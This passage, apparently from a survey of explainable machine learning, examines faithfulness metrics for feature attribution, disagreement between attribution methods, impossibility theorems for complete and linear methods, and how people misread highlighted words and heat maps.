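Higher values are better for both metrics. They use the sizes of the relevance scores as well as their order, which Huang and Chan found makes comparisons unfair. Suppose one method gives four words scores of 0.81, 0.16, 0.09 and 0.04, and another gives the square roots of those, 0.9, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2. Both methods rank the words in the same order, but the first keeps 1.1 words on average and the second keeps 1.8. The second will usually get a better Soft-NS simply because the model sees more of the text.

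Their versions, π-Soft-NS and π-Soft-NC, raise every score to a power α, chosen so that the average score equals a fixed share π:

(1/m) · Σᵢ sᵢ^α = π

where m is the number of words. For π = 0.45, the first method in the example needs α = 0.5, which turns its scores into those of the second, and the two get the same result. Huang and Chan repeat the test for values of π from 0.05 to 0.95 and report the area under the resulting curve.

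The table gives results for eight methods, using Llama on IMDb film reviews. For the last column, the researchers also kept the model's attention weights at their original values while removing words. Their own method, Grad-ELLM, combines slopes with attention.

| Method | Words kept by Soft-NS | Soft-NS | π-Soft-NS | π-Soft-NS, attention held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 | 0.572 | 0.644 |
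| Random scores | 80 | 0.132 | 0.557 | 0.582 |
| Integrated gradients | 18 | 0.089 | 0.412 | 0.629 |
| DeepLIFT | 20 | 0.087 | 0.401 | 0.633 |
| Gradient | 21 | 0.087 | 0.420 | 0.624 |
| Gradient times input | 19 | 0.086 | 0.384 | 0.632 |
| Attention | 17 | 0.052 | 0.526 | 0.649 |
| Value Zeroing | 8 | 0.032 | 0.398 | 0.645 |

Under the original metric, the two methods that kept the most words took the top two places, and Value Zeroing, which kept only eight, came last. Fixing the amount kept raised attention from seventh place to third, but random scores stayed second even though they contain no information about the model. Random scores fell to last place only when the attention weights were also fixed, with attention then first and Value Zeroing second.

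When a method loses to random scores in the third column, the reason may be that the test doesn't work for that model and those texts. On Mistral, another language model, random scores had the best average on π-Soft-NC, 0.548 against 0.491 for Grad-ELLM. Huang and Chan suggest that Mistral relies less on a few key tokens and more on the wider context. If so, the test can't tell good scores from meaningless ones on such a model. Results were better on the 70-billion-parameter Llama, where random scores came last on average in the test that keeps words but still beat three of the seven real methods in the test that removes them.

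Soft removal doesn't solve the problem of unfamiliar inputs either. For random scores on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the area for π-Soft-NC was 2.38 with the smaller Llama. Removing some of the words therefore moved the output, on average, more than twice as far as blanking the entire text. A few questions with a very small D₀ could inflate this average, but lost evidence alone can't easily explain why removing part of a text would change the output more than removing all of it.

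*Noiser* (Ghasemi Madani, Gema and colleagues, 2025) also ranks methods with the uncorrected metrics. It proposes a method that adds noise to one token at a time and measures the fall in the answer's probability. To compare methods, it sums Soft-NS and Soft-NC and reports the logarithm of the ratio to random scores. On short factual prompts, the new method averaged 1.81 over six models, and the next best, gradient times input, averaged 0.59. Some of this gap may come from differences in how many words each method kept, which the metrics don't control for.

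### Planting the answer

A tester can avoid some of these problems by deciding in advance what the model should depend on. For example, the tester could add a made-up word such as "zorble" to film reviews and label every review that contains it positive. After training a classifier on these reviews, the tester checks whether an attribution method gives "zorble" the highest score. In a review of 50 words, random scoring would rank "zorble" first 2% of the time.

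Planting a word in the data doesn't guarantee that the model uses it. The classifier might still rely on "superb" and "wonderful", in which case a faithful method should rank those words first. The tester therefore has to check the model's behaviour too, for instance by adding "zorble" to negative reviews and seeing whether the predictions change. A tester who writes the model by hand already knows how it uses its inputs. The small ReLU network in which raising x₂ lowers the output is a test of this kind, and guided backpropagation fails it by always giving x₂ a score of zero. Hooker and colleagues used artificial data for a similar purpose, but to check ROAR itself.

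The kind of dependence matters as much as whether the model has learned it. Suppose the output is 1 when the planted condition holds and 0 otherwise, and every planted word is present in the text:

| Planted condition | Occlusion | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| One codeword | 1 | 1 |
| Both of two codewords | 1 and 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Either of two codewords | 0 and 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 |

Occlusion passes the first two tests and fails the third, because removing one codeword has no effect while the other is present. It would get a perfect result on a benchmark that planted only single words. In the second row, the two methods identify the same words as important but give them different scores. Planted tests are therefore better for checking whether a method finds the right words than for checking its exact scores.

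A planted clue is also usually simpler than real evidence. A single strange word that decides the label is easy to find, so finding it is weak evidence that a method will find the reasons for a judgment that depends on tone, negation and several phrases at once.

### How far the methods disagree

Without a reliable test for choosing one method, users often try several and compare the results. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who use these methods at work. Twenty-two said they almost always use more than one for the same prediction, and 21 said the results often disagree. They cared about which inputs ranked highest, their order and their signs. Nearly all thought score sizes couldn't be compared directly across methods.

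The researchers then compared LIME, Kernel SHAP and four gradient methods. They measured "feature agreement", the share of top inputs that two methods have in common, and the stricter "rank agreement", the share that both methods also put in the same position. If one method's top three are age, prior offences and sex, and another's are prior offences, sex and age, feature agreement is 1 and rank agreement is 0.

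On COMPAS, a table of defendants with seven columns, 14 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the columns in partly opposite orders (a negative rank correlation) for multiple defendants. Some methods still shared most of their top five columns, but two random rankings of seven columns would share 71% of their top five on average.

The methods disagreed more on news articles, where the researchers compared the top 11 words, about a quarter of the text. Rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs. Gradient and gradient times input had a higher feature agreement than most pairs, at 0.61, compared with about 0.25 for random choices. *Order in the Court* (2021) had already found little agreement on language tasks among LIME, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT, two versions of SHAP and attention.

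For photographs, agreement between methods depended on which parts of the image they scored. LIME and Kernel SHAP scored large regions, and their rankings had a correlation of 0.90. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages slopes over noisy copies of the image, scored single pixels, and their rankings had a correlation of 0.001. The agreement between LIME and Kernel SHAP isn't strong evidence that they were right, since both fit a linear model to copies of the image with regions missing. On the news articles, where both scored words, LIME's average rank correlation with the other methods was 0.273, compared with 0.113 for Kernel SHAP.

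Two methods can disagree without either being wrong. Across the tabular models, gradient and SmoothGrad agreed closely with each other, as did gradient times input and integrated gradients, but the two pairs disagreed with one another. The first pair measures only slopes, while the second also takes the input's value into account, so they can rank a column with a steep slope and a small value differently.

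Users rarely resolve disagreements between explanations by working out which question each method answers. Krishna and colleagues showed 25 people pairs of conflicting explanations for the COMPAS model and asked which they would rely on. Participants chose Kernel SHAP 66.7% of the times it appeared and gradient times input 7.0%. About a third of their reasons concerned a method's theory or how recent it was, and another third were that the explanation matched their intuition. Relying on intuition favours the more plausible explanation, which may be the less faithful one.

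Anyone who uses a faithfulness test to choose a scoring method must first choose a test. *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics*, which compares such tests on tabular data, notes that there are now so many tests that users still don't know how to proceed.

### What a good result supports

The tests support different conclusions, even when papers report all of them as "faithfulness":

| Test | What a good result supports | What remains uncertain |
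|---|---|---|
| Deletion, comprehensiveness | Removing these parts in this way changes the model's output | Whether the model lost evidence or reacted to a strange input |
| Insertion, sufficiency | These parts are nearly enough to produce the output | Whether the model needed them, since others may also be enough |
| ROAR | The removed parts held information about the label that the rest couldn't replace | Whether the original model used that information |
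| Keep and retrain | The kept parts hold enough information for a new model | Whether the original model used them in the same way |
| π-Soft metrics | The scores predict the effect of random removal better than another method's, at equal amounts kept | Whether the test works on this model, unless random scores do clearly worse |
| Planted truth | The method finds this kind of dependence in this kind of model | Whether it finds dependences that are weaker or more complicated |
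| Agreement between methods | The result doesn't depend on the choice between those methods | Whether the methods share the same error |

A randomization test shows only that the map depends on what the network learned. Most published results are averages over hundreds or thousands of inputs, so they measure a method's overall performance, not the faithfulness of any one map. To check a single map, a user can remove the highest-scoring parts of the input, remove the same number of other parts for comparison, and repeat both with a different filler. If removing the highest-scoring parts changes the output clearly more each time, that is good evidence that this output depends on them.

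## What may a user infer from a score, and what not?

A loan applicant who sees a positive relevance score for income might conclude that a higher income would raise the chance of approval. A doctor who sees a score near zero for a watermark on an X-ray might conclude that the model ignores the watermark. Both conclusions can be wrong even when the software computes the scores correctly, because they predict what the model would do if the input changed, and some of the most popular attribution methods don't measure that.

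### Three models with one input

Suppose a model has a single input with a value of 1, and the baseline is 0. Model A has the same slope throughout, while models B and C change direction at 0.5:

| Model | Slope up to 0.5 | Slope after 0.5 | Output at 0 | Output at 1 | Score | Output at 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.1 |
| B | 4 | −2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 |
| C | 4 | −4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.4 |

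With only one input, completeness requires the score to equal the output at 1 minus the output at 0. Integrated gradients and the Shapley value both give the scores in the table.

Models A and B have the same score, but raising the input raises A's output and lowers B's. Model C has a score of zero, yet its output changes more than A's or B's.

We can construct more of these models by choosing any score φ and any slope m at the input. The score here is the average of the two slopes, so the slope up to 0.5 must be 2φ − m. For example, a score of −1 and a slope of 1 at the input require a slope of −3 up to 0.5. The score alone therefore doesn't rule out any slope at the input.

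Complete scores may not describe how a model behaves near the input, because they must add up to the difference between its outputs at the input and at the baseline. Suppose a model outputs 0 when x₁ is below zero and 1 otherwise, and x₁ is negative at the baseline and 5 at the input. Small changes to x₁ around 5 don't affect the output, so scores that described the model's behaviour there would all be zero, but complete scores must add up to 1. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) uses a function of this kind to prove that completeness conflicts with a local version of the sensitivity axiom.

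### The impossibility theorem

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022), Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved that the same problem affects every attribution method that is complete and linear, provided that the model could be any member of a rich enough class. Linear here means that when a model adds up separate functions of its inputs, each input's score depends only on that input's function. Integrated gradients has both properties, and so does SHAP in its usual form, which treats the columns as independent. Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result for the original definition of SHAP but did not prove one.

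We can treat the user's problem as a hypothesis test. The user picks one input and wants to know how the output changes when that input moves by up to δ in either direction. The test compares two candidate answers, g₀ and g₁. For a loan applicant, g₀ could be that the output rises with income, and g₁ that it falls. The user sees only the scores and applies a rule h that turns them into a probability of rejecting g₀.

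Let F₀ be the set of models that behave like g₀ near the input, F₁ the set of models that behave like g₁, and Φ(f) the scores for model f. Two numbers then measure how good the rule is:

specificity = min over f in F₀ of [1 − h(Φ(f))]

sensitivity = min over f in F₁ of h(Φ(f))

Specificity is the chance of correctly keeping g₀, and sensitivity is the chance of correctly rejecting it, each for the model on which the rule does worst. Someone who ignores the scores and rejects g₀ with a probability of 0.3 gets a specificity of 0.7 and a sensitivity of 0.3. For guesses of this kind, the two numbers always add up to 1. The theorem states that for every rule h,

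specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

No way of reading the scores can therefore guarantee better results than guessing.

One of the proof's two assumptions concerns the input and the baseline. The input must be able to take any value in some interval that extends more than δ to either side of its actual value, and part of the baseline must lie in that interval but more than δ from the actual value. For SHAP, one training example in that region is enough. In the example with three models, δ can be anything below 0.5, and the baseline of 0 is far enough away.

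The other assumption is that the class of models includes every model that follows g₀ or g₁ within δ of the input's value and consists of two linear pieces elsewhere. Large enough ReLU networks can represent any piecewise linear function, so they meet this condition when g₀ and g₁ are piecewise linear. The assumption is about which models the user can't rule out in advance, so the trained model itself doesn't need to have an odd shape.

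To prove the theorem, Bilodeau and colleagues take any score φ and any behaviour g, and construct a model that has both. The model uses only the chosen input, follows g within δ of that input's value, and continues as a straight line on each side. The method is linear, so the score depends only on this one function. Since the method is also complete, the score equals the output at the input minus the average output over the baseline. Changing the slope of an outer line changes that average without affecting anything within δ, so some slope gives exactly the score φ. The formula 2φ − m served the same purpose in the example.

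The proof then constructs two models with the same scores, one that follows g₀ and one that follows g₁. Because the user's rule depends only on the scores, it rejects g₀ with the same probability p for both models. Its specificity is at most 1 − p and its sensitivity is at most p, so their sum is at most 1.

The theorem applies to two common uses of relevance scores. One is recourse, which means telling people which way to change an input to get a better result. The other is checking whether a model depends on something it should ignore, such as the watermark. In both cases, the user has to distinguish between model behaviours that can produce identical scores.

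The theorem applies only to methods that are both complete and linear, which excludes plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME. This is narrower than Sarpong and Commey's description of it as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements. But a method outside the theorem can still fail. With a single input, occlusion also returns 1, 1 and 0 for models A, B and C. Bilodeau and colleagues also cite a proof by Fokkema and colleagues that methods whose scores change continuously with the input can give wrong advice about recourse near a decision boundary, where the right direction suddenly switches.

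### How often does this happen?

The theorem is about the worst case, so scores could still be right for most models. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also studied a very simple family of models, f(x) = axⁿ − x, with a drawn at random from a standard normal distribution. For instance, let n = 2 and x = 1, and let the baseline be −0.8 half the time and 0.8 the other half. The score is then 0.36a − 1, while the slope is 2a − 1. Whenever a lies between 0.5 and 2.78, raising the input slightly raises the output, but the score is negative. That is the case for about 31% of the models. They prove that the sign of the score is wrong for more than a quarter of the models in such families. (The proof requires the baseline values to average zero, which the stated conditions leave out.)

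They also tested trained networks on eight datasets. Five were tables describing wines, credit applications, chess positions, proteins and abalones. The other three were image sets: handwritten digits, clothing and the small photographs of CIFAR-10. For each dataset, they trained ten networks from different random starting points and picked 20 test examples.

To measure a network's response to one input, the researchers moved that input by up to 10% of its range in each direction and ran the network on 20 altered copies. They then tried to predict the response from the input's score. In the recourse task, they used the score's sign and size to predict whether raising or lowering the input would give the higher output. In the other task, they used only its size to predict whether the output would vary more than in 80% of comparison cases.

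SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as random guessing in almost all the experiments, although the classification networks were right on 80% to 100% of the test data. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better than guessing on some of the tabular datasets. On images, no method clearly beat guessing.

The results for tables are more important than those for images, where Bilodeau and colleagues tested ten individual pixels at a time. People who look at a heat map rarely want to know what would happen if a single pixel became slightly brighter. The experiments also do not show how well the scores predict the effects of larger changes, such as replacing an input with its baseline value.

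### When the scores do answer the question

In a linear model, a user can find an input's weight by dividing its score from a complete and linear method by the difference between the input and its baseline. The weight predicts the effect of any change to that input. The sign of the score alone doesn't show whether increasing the input would raise or lower the output. Suppose a lender's model subtracts 3 points for every missed payment, the baseline is two missed payments, and an applicant has missed one. The relevance score for missed payments is −3 × (1 − 2) = +3. The positive score is correct, because the applicant has missed fewer payments than the baseline, but missing another payment would lower the output.

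Gradients are correct for small enough changes to the input. At the input, the gradients of models A, B and C are 1, −2 and −4. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that a user can always determine from the gradient whether the output is sensitive to an input within some sufficiently small range, provided the slope exists. They also prove that complete and linear methods can't guarantee better results than guessing, even within that range.

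That range may be far too small to be useful. The function f(x) = x + 0.001 · sin(5000x) always stays within 0.001 of x, but its gradient varies between −4 and 6. Even where the gradient is negative, raising the input by 0.1 raises the output by about 0.1.

Knowing more about the model in advance also helps. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) gives a test for whether an explanation tells the user anything substantial about a model beyond its prediction. The test starts with all the models the user considers possible and keeps those that give the observed output. It then removes the models that would have a different explanation. The explanation is informative if this second step lowers the set's Rademacher complexity, a measure of how well a set of functions can fit random labels.

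By this standard, a gradient is uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function, but informative if the user knows limits on how steep the model's slopes are and how quickly they change. SHAP scores are uninformative if the model could be a decision tree of any depth, but informative if the depth has a known limit. This is because the SHAP scores for an input depend only on the model's average output and its outputs for inputs that share at least one value with that input. A deep enough tree can behave almost arbitrarily on all other inputs.

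Even an exactly correct score may not show how the prediction would change if the input changed. If a model adds up a separate function of each input, an input's SHAP score is its function's value for that input minus the function's average. A user who sees a score of 2 for income knows that income added 2 points more than average to this prediction. But if the function for income can have any shape, the user still doesn't know what a slightly higher income would add.

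Günther and colleagues conclude that explanations of this kind are meaningless for audits and regulation unless the developer vouches that the model is simple or that the explanation stays stable for nearby inputs. "Meaningless" is too strong for a person who only wants to know how one output differs from a baseline, since complete scores show this. The word is fairer for someone who wants to contest a decision by arguing about what would have happened with different inputs.

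Bilodeau and colleagues recommend a more direct approach, which is to decide exactly what one wants to know and then run the model on changed inputs. Running the three models at 0.9 and 1.1 is enough to tell them apart:

| Model | Output at 0.9 | Output at 1 | Output at 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 1 | 1.1 |
| B | 1.2 | 1 | 0.8 |
| C | 0.4 | 0 | −0.4 |

A user can plot a model's output for a few dozen values of one column in a table. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs that change together. Suppose a watermark covers ten pixels, and the user wants to know whether changing them by 5% could move the output by more than 1%. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect such an effect over 90% of the time, with no false positives. The calculation assumes a known limit on how fast the output can change, because otherwise an effect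 could lie between the values tested.

### Inputs that act together

One score per input can't show whether two inputs contributed separately or only in combination. At x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 3, compare the earlier example with a model that simply adds its inputs:

| Model | Output | Scores | Output if x₂ is set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ · x₂ + x₁ | 8 | (5, 3) | 2 |
| 2.5x₁ + x₂ | 8 | (5, 3) | 5 |

Integrated gradients and the Shapley value give both models the same scores. A user who subtracts x₂'s score of 3 from the output of 8 would predict an output of 5 without x₂, but this is correct only for the second model.

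*Aumann-SHAP* (2026) proposes calculating the amount that each group of inputs adds jointly and keeping it separate until the end. For the first model, this keeps the 6 from the product apart from the 2 that x₁ adds by itself. Integrated gradients never separates the two. Reporting joint amounts makes the explanation more accurate but harder to read, since a text of 50 words has 1,225 pairs of words.

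Interactions can also hide an effect completely. Bilodeau and colleagues quote a study of cancer trials in which Liu and colleagues interpreted Shapley values near zero as showing that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the hazard ratio, a measure of patients' risk of dying. The following invented numbers show how that interpretation can fail:

| Criteria applied | Hazard ratio |
|---|---|
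| Neither | 0.80 |
| Only the first | 0.70 |
| Only the second | 0.70 |
| Both | 0.80 |

Adding the first criterion lowers the hazard ratio by 0.10 if the second is absent and raises it by 0.10 if the second is present. Its Shapley value is the average of these two changes, which is zero, and the same is true of the second criterion. Yet if a trial applies both, dropping either one lowers the hazard ratio from 0.80 to 0.70.

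### Inputs that carry the same information

In the earlier example of two columns that always hold the same number, the models x₁, x₂ and 6x₁ − 5x₂ give the same output for every row of the data. For the input (1, 1), SHAP in its usual form gives them scores of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (6, −5). Each set of scores correctly describes how its model would respond if the two columns held different numbers. But they never do in the data, so someone who reads −5 as strong evidence against the outcome would be describing a situation that never occurs there.

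Training can produce any of these models, so retraining may change the ranking of the columns. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when columns are collinear, meaning that some can be closely predicted from others, no ranking based on a single model can be faithful, stable and complete at once. In the example, a faithful ranking puts x₁ first for one of the first two models and x₂ first for the other, so it isn't stable. A tie would be stable but not complete, because it leaves the two columns unordered.

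The pair's total is safer to use than either score alone, because in all three models the two scores add up to 1. A low score for a person's postcode doesn't show that a model ignores location, so a developer checking whether the model uses the postcode should look at its score together with those of other columns that reveal where the person lives.

### A map shows where, not what

A heat map can show that a face classifier depends on the nose without showing which property of the nose matters. *Identifying Spurious Correlations using Counterfactual Alignment* (Cohen, Blankemeier and Chaudhari, 2023) compares two classifiers, one for pointy noses and one for big noses. Maps of the same face made with gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation highlighted the same area for both classifiers, so comparing the maps wouldn't reveal that the classifiers respond to different properties.

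Editing the images revealed the difference. Software turned each photograph into a compact code, altered the code until the "pointy nose" classifier's output fell, and turned the result back into a picture. The "big nose" classifier then received the edited picture. On average, its output rose by 0.86 for every 1.00 that the "pointy nose" classifier's output fell, so the two classifiers tend to respond in opposite ways to the same edit. The method can only make changes that the image software can produce, so it can miss other properties that a classifier uses.

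Two different models can also have the same scores when their inputs are simple numbers. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (Ambsdorf, 2022) describes two models that each receive two numbers. One returns the second number. The other returns −1 if the second number is zero and 1 otherwise. Both outputs depend only on the second number, so both models' relevance scores are (0, 1) when scaled to add up to 1. For the input (12, 3), the outputs are 3 and 1. Changing the 3 to a 4 raises the first model's output to 4 and leaves the second's at 1.

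Ambsdorf uses this example to discuss models that explain their own answers in words. If the written explanation describes how the model reached its answer, then similar parts of the input should be relevant to the answer and the explanation. But similar scores are not enough to show that the explanation is faithful, because the model may have used those parts differently. Ambsdorf conjectures that consistent similarity over a large and complicated set of tasks would be convincing, but gives no proof. The nose classifiers are a reason for caution, because these trained networks respond in opposite ways and still have very similar maps, at least in the published example.

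### The model and the world

Even a perfect description of how a model uses its inputs doesn't show what changing those inputs would do in the world. In Ribeiro and colleagues' imaginary flu diagnosis, a headache counts in favour of flu because flu causes headaches. A painkiller may remove the headache and lower the model's output, but the patient still has flu.

An input that causes the predicted outcome can also score zero. Suppose a model predicts lung cancer from a table with one column for smoking and another for nicotine stains. If nearly all smokers can be identified by their stains, the trained model might use only the stains. Smoking would then score zero and the stains would score highly, even though removing the stains would not lower anyone's risk of cancer.

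Giving advice on recourse is also difficult because changing one thing in a person's life often changes others. Suppose a lender's linear model adds 2 points for every $10,000 of income and 1 point for every year in the current job. An applicant with five years in her job moves to one that pays $10,000 more. She gains 2 points for the income and loses 5 for the years, so her total falls by 3. The scores described the model correctly, but they didn't show that a new job would change both inputs.

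Sarpong and Commey say that confusing relevance with causal effect is a major source of misinterpretation in high-stakes fields. They point out that a score has a causal meaning only under assumptions about how the data came about, and that people rarely state these assumptions. Changing a model's input and running it again is an experiment on the model, so it supports claims about what causes the model's output to change, but claims about what causes cancer or unpaid loans need evidence from outside the model.

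### Which inferences hold

A non-zero score can be good evidence that the model uses an input, though an input that scores zero may still matter, as model C showed. Integrated gradients and the usual form of SHAP give unused inputs a score of zero, so a non-zero score that isn't due to approximation error means that the model depends on the input somewhere, though perhaps only for combinations of input values that never occur in the data.

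| Inference | Verdict | Reason or conditions |
|---|---|---|
| The scores from a complete method add up to the output minus the output at the baseline | Sound | Completeness means exactly this, apart from approximation error |
| Replacing this part with this filler lowers the output by its occlusion score | Sound | Occlusion measures this change directly |
| A small enough increase in an input with a positive gradient raises the output | Sound | The range may be much smaller than the change that interests the user |
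| The model uses this input, because its score isn't zero | Sound under stated conditions | The method must always give zero to unused inputs, and the score must exceed approximation error |
| Raising an input with a positive integrated gradients or SHAP score raises the output | Sound under stated conditions | The model must be linear and the input above its baseline |
| An input with an integrated gradients or SHAP score of zero has no effect | Sound under stated conditions | The model must be linear and the input different from its baseline |
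| Returning two inputs to the baseline lowers the output by the sum of their integrated gradients scores | Sound under stated conditions | The model must add up separate functions of its inputs |
| A retrained model would rank the columns in the same order | Unsound | Columns with the same information can swap places |
| The map highlights the nose, so the model responds to how pointy it is | Unsound | The model may respond to another property of the nose |
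| Two models with the same scores follow the same rule | Unsound | Different calculations can give equal scores |
| Changing this factor in the world would change the real outcome | Unsound | The scores describe the model, and the factor may be only a symptom |

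## What do people take from highlighted words and heat maps?

The way software displays a score can make a person misjudge how high it is. People also tend to read a reason into a highlighted word, although the score contains none. Other inferences from the scores would fail even if a person read them perfectly.

### From scores to colours

Software turns relevance scores into colours in several steps, and each step involves a choice that can change what a person sees.

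For text, the software may first have to combine the scores for the numbers in a word's embedding into one score for the word. If these scores are 0.3 and −0.3, their sum is 0 but their Euclidean norm is about 0.42, so the word can look irrelevant or important depending on which method the software uses.

Language models split many uncommon words into pieces, each with its own score, so the software has to combine those scores. It then keeps or drops the signs, rescales the scores, hides the small ones and picks the colours.

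Suppose a classifier calls the sentence "A flawed but unforgettable film" positive. The model splits "unforgettable" into "un", "forget" and "table", and their relevance scores (invented for this example) are 0.40, −0.25 and 0.20. One display adds the scores of a word's pieces, keeping their signs. It shows positive totals in green and negative totals in red, and uses full colour only for a total of 1. A second display ignores the signs when adding, then divides each word's total by the highest total. It uses shades of orange and leaves any word below 0.30 blank.

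| Word | Score with sign | Signed display | Unsigned display |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.00 | Blank | Blank |
| flawed | −0.40 | Red, 0.40 | Orange, 0.47 |
| but | 0.25 | Green, 0.25 | Blank |
| unforgettable | 0.35 | Green, 0.35 | Orange, 1.00 |
| film | 0.10 | Green, 0.10 | Blank |

In the signed display, "flawed" has the strongest colour and clearly counts against the answer. In the unsigned display, "unforgettable" is more than twice as strong as "flawed", and both seem to support the answer. Either display is defensible, because the signed one preserves the total of 0.30 and the unsigned one makes it easier to see which words had large scores in either direction.

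Rescaling also hides how strong the scores are. If the software rescales each text separately, the top word gets the darkest shade whether its score is 0.02 or 0.80. In *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023) used a single scale for the whole experiment. They divided every SHAP value by the highest in their data, 0.405, to use the full range of colours, so the darkest shade stood for 0.405 rather than 1.

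### How important does a shaded word look?

*Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text* (Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues, 2022) tested whether people read the colours as intended. Fifty crowdworkers each saw 150 short sentences from English online reviews. The researchers told them that the colours explained a model that judges sentiment, with darker red meaning a higher score. Participants rated how important one randomly chosen word per sentence had been to the model, from 1 ("not important at all") to 7 ("very important"), giving 7,500 ratings in total.

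The scores were random, with a new set for each participant, so the same word appeared in many shades. This let the researchers separate the effect of the colour from that of the word. Since nobody can say which rating is correct for a given shade, they looked for differences in the ratings that the shade didn't explain. Their statistical model added up a separate curve for each factor, such as shade or word length, and allowed for participants who tended to give high ratings.

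Shade had by far the largest effect, so participants did follow the colours on the whole. But several other factors also changed the ratings:

| Factor | Effect on ratings | Explanation that Schuff and colleagues suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Word length | Rose up to about eight characters, then fell | A longer word has a larger coloured area (the fall needs another explanation) |
| Sentence length | Lower in longer sentences | With a wider range of colours, people are less sure which shade is the maximum |
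| Position in the series | Rose over the 150 sentences | People start cautiously to leave room for more extreme cases |
| Rank of the word's score in its sentence | Lower when more of the other words scored higher, even at the same shade | People compare words with each other |
| Sentiment of the word | Higher for strongly positive or negative words | People mix in their own view of what matters |

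The participants' comments support some of these explanations. One gave "Best" a 2 because other words in the sentence were a deeper red. Another gave a red full stop only a 3 because they didn't see why it would be important. Participants also seemed to treat a very light shade as fundamentally different from no visible shade, although the underlying scores hardly differ. One wrote that the model "probably didn't even notice" a surname. Software that leaves low scores blank may encourage this mistake.

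Schuff and colleagues repeated the study with 25 German speakers and a fact-checking task. Word length, sentence length and position in the series affected the ratings again, but the score's rank didn't. Capital letters, the word's place in the sentence and its grammatical role also affected the ratings, though they hadn't in English.

A third study, with 60 new participants and English reviews, used integrated gradients scores from a real sentiment model. With the ordinary heat map, word length and rank again affected the ratings, as did how common the word was. Sentence length and position in the series had no significant effect. Word length was the only irrelevant factor that distorted the ratings in all three studies.

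### Two attempts to correct the display

In the third study, participants also saw two alternatives to the ordinary heat map, with 50 sentences in each display. One showed the scores as bars in a separate area, with equal space for every word and a fixed scale from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top. With the bars, the effect of word length disappeared, but the effect of rank remained, although Schuff and colleagues had expected the fixed scale to stop people from comparing words with each other.

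The other alternative kept the heat map but adjusted its colours. Software used the statistical model from the first study to predict which words people would overrate or underrate, then lightened or darkened those words in small steps. For the text "many thanks 2scompany ...", it predicted that people would overrate "thanks", so it lightened that word and darkened the rest.

With the adjusted colours, ratings no longer changed over the series. This is weaker evidence than the result for bars, because position in the series had no significant effect on ratings of the ordinary heat map in that study either. Word length still distorted the ratings, but in a different way. The adjustment can also give two words with equal scores different shades, so anyone who reads exact values off a colour scale will get them wrong.

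Most of the other distortions remained with both alternatives. Ratings were also lower overall with bars than with the ordinary heat map, and higher with the adjusted colours.

### The effect of the word next to it

People read many words as parts of phrases, but a heat map gives each word its own colour. Jacovi and colleagues therefore asked whether the shade of "New" changes how important "York" looks. They used the same rating task with 150 sentences from Wikipedia and an imagined fact-checking model. They analysed ratings from 64 people who saw random scores and 36 who saw SHAP values from a real language model.

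When the scores were random, people's importance ratings for a medium-shaded word shifted towards the shade of the word to its left if the two words formed a common phrase. For example, a darker "New" could make "York" seem more important. Psychologists call this assimilation. Neighbours on either side that weren't part of the same phrase had the opposite effect, called contrast, so a darker neighbour made the word seem less important.

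The pattern was different with SHAP values, where only the word to the right had a significant effect, and only within a phrase. That word caused assimilation when the rated word's score was low and contrast when it was medium. Jacovi and colleagues suggest that the results differed because the SHAP values of neighbouring words are related, while random scores are independent. But two of the three effects in the random experiment only narrowly reached statistical significance, and the SHAP experiment was small. So the experiments are better evidence that neighbouring words affect ratings than of the direction of the effect.

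The study also reproduced some of the 2022 findings. Word length and position in the series affected the ratings with both random scores and SHAP values, while sentence length had no effect with either. Jacovi and colleagues report an effect of capital letters in both experiments, but in their detailed results the effect is significant only for random scores.

### Readers supply a reason

Someone who judges every shade correctly may still misunderstand why a word mattered. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, distinguish two ways people explain behaviour. Causal attribution identifies the events that led to a decision, while social attribution assigns intentions and beliefs to whoever made it. People readily make social attributions. In a 1944 experiment by Heider and Simmel, people described moving shapes as having emotions and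 intentions. Similarly, someone who sees a translation program always make "doctor" male may conclude that the program believes all doctors are men.

Jacovi and Goldberg describe two ways people can interpret highlighted text. They may take it as a summary, meaning that the model first picked out everything important and then based its decision on that. Or they may take it as evidence, meaning that the model decided first and the highlighted words support its decision. Relevance scores don't establish either interpretation, because they measure only how much the output depended on each word, under the method's assumptions.

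Jacovi and Goldberg's main example is a kind of model in which a selector picks some words and a predictor receives only those words. The highlights are faithful in the sense that they show exactly what the predictor received. In their hypothetical case, such a model classifies this film review as negative: "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short." The selector has learned to associate "Iran" with negative reviews, but it is also trained to choose words that people would highlight, so it sends "disappointed" to the predictor. A reader would assume that the model misjudged an ambiguous word, but changing "Iran" to "Hawaii" would make the answer positive.

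A faithful attribution method applied to the whole model should give "Iran" a high score. But even when a score is faithful, readers can be wrong about the reason for it. If "disappointed" is dark red, they may think the model understood the reviewer's complaint. The model may only have learned that the word is common in negative reviews, and it might react the same way to "not disappointed".

Jacovi and Goldberg also tested real models with selectors. They trained a separate classifier to predict each model's answer from only the positions of the highlights. For one model on film reviews, the classifier was right 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The positions therefore contained information that a person reading the highlighted words would probably miss, though this doesn't prove that the predictor used it.

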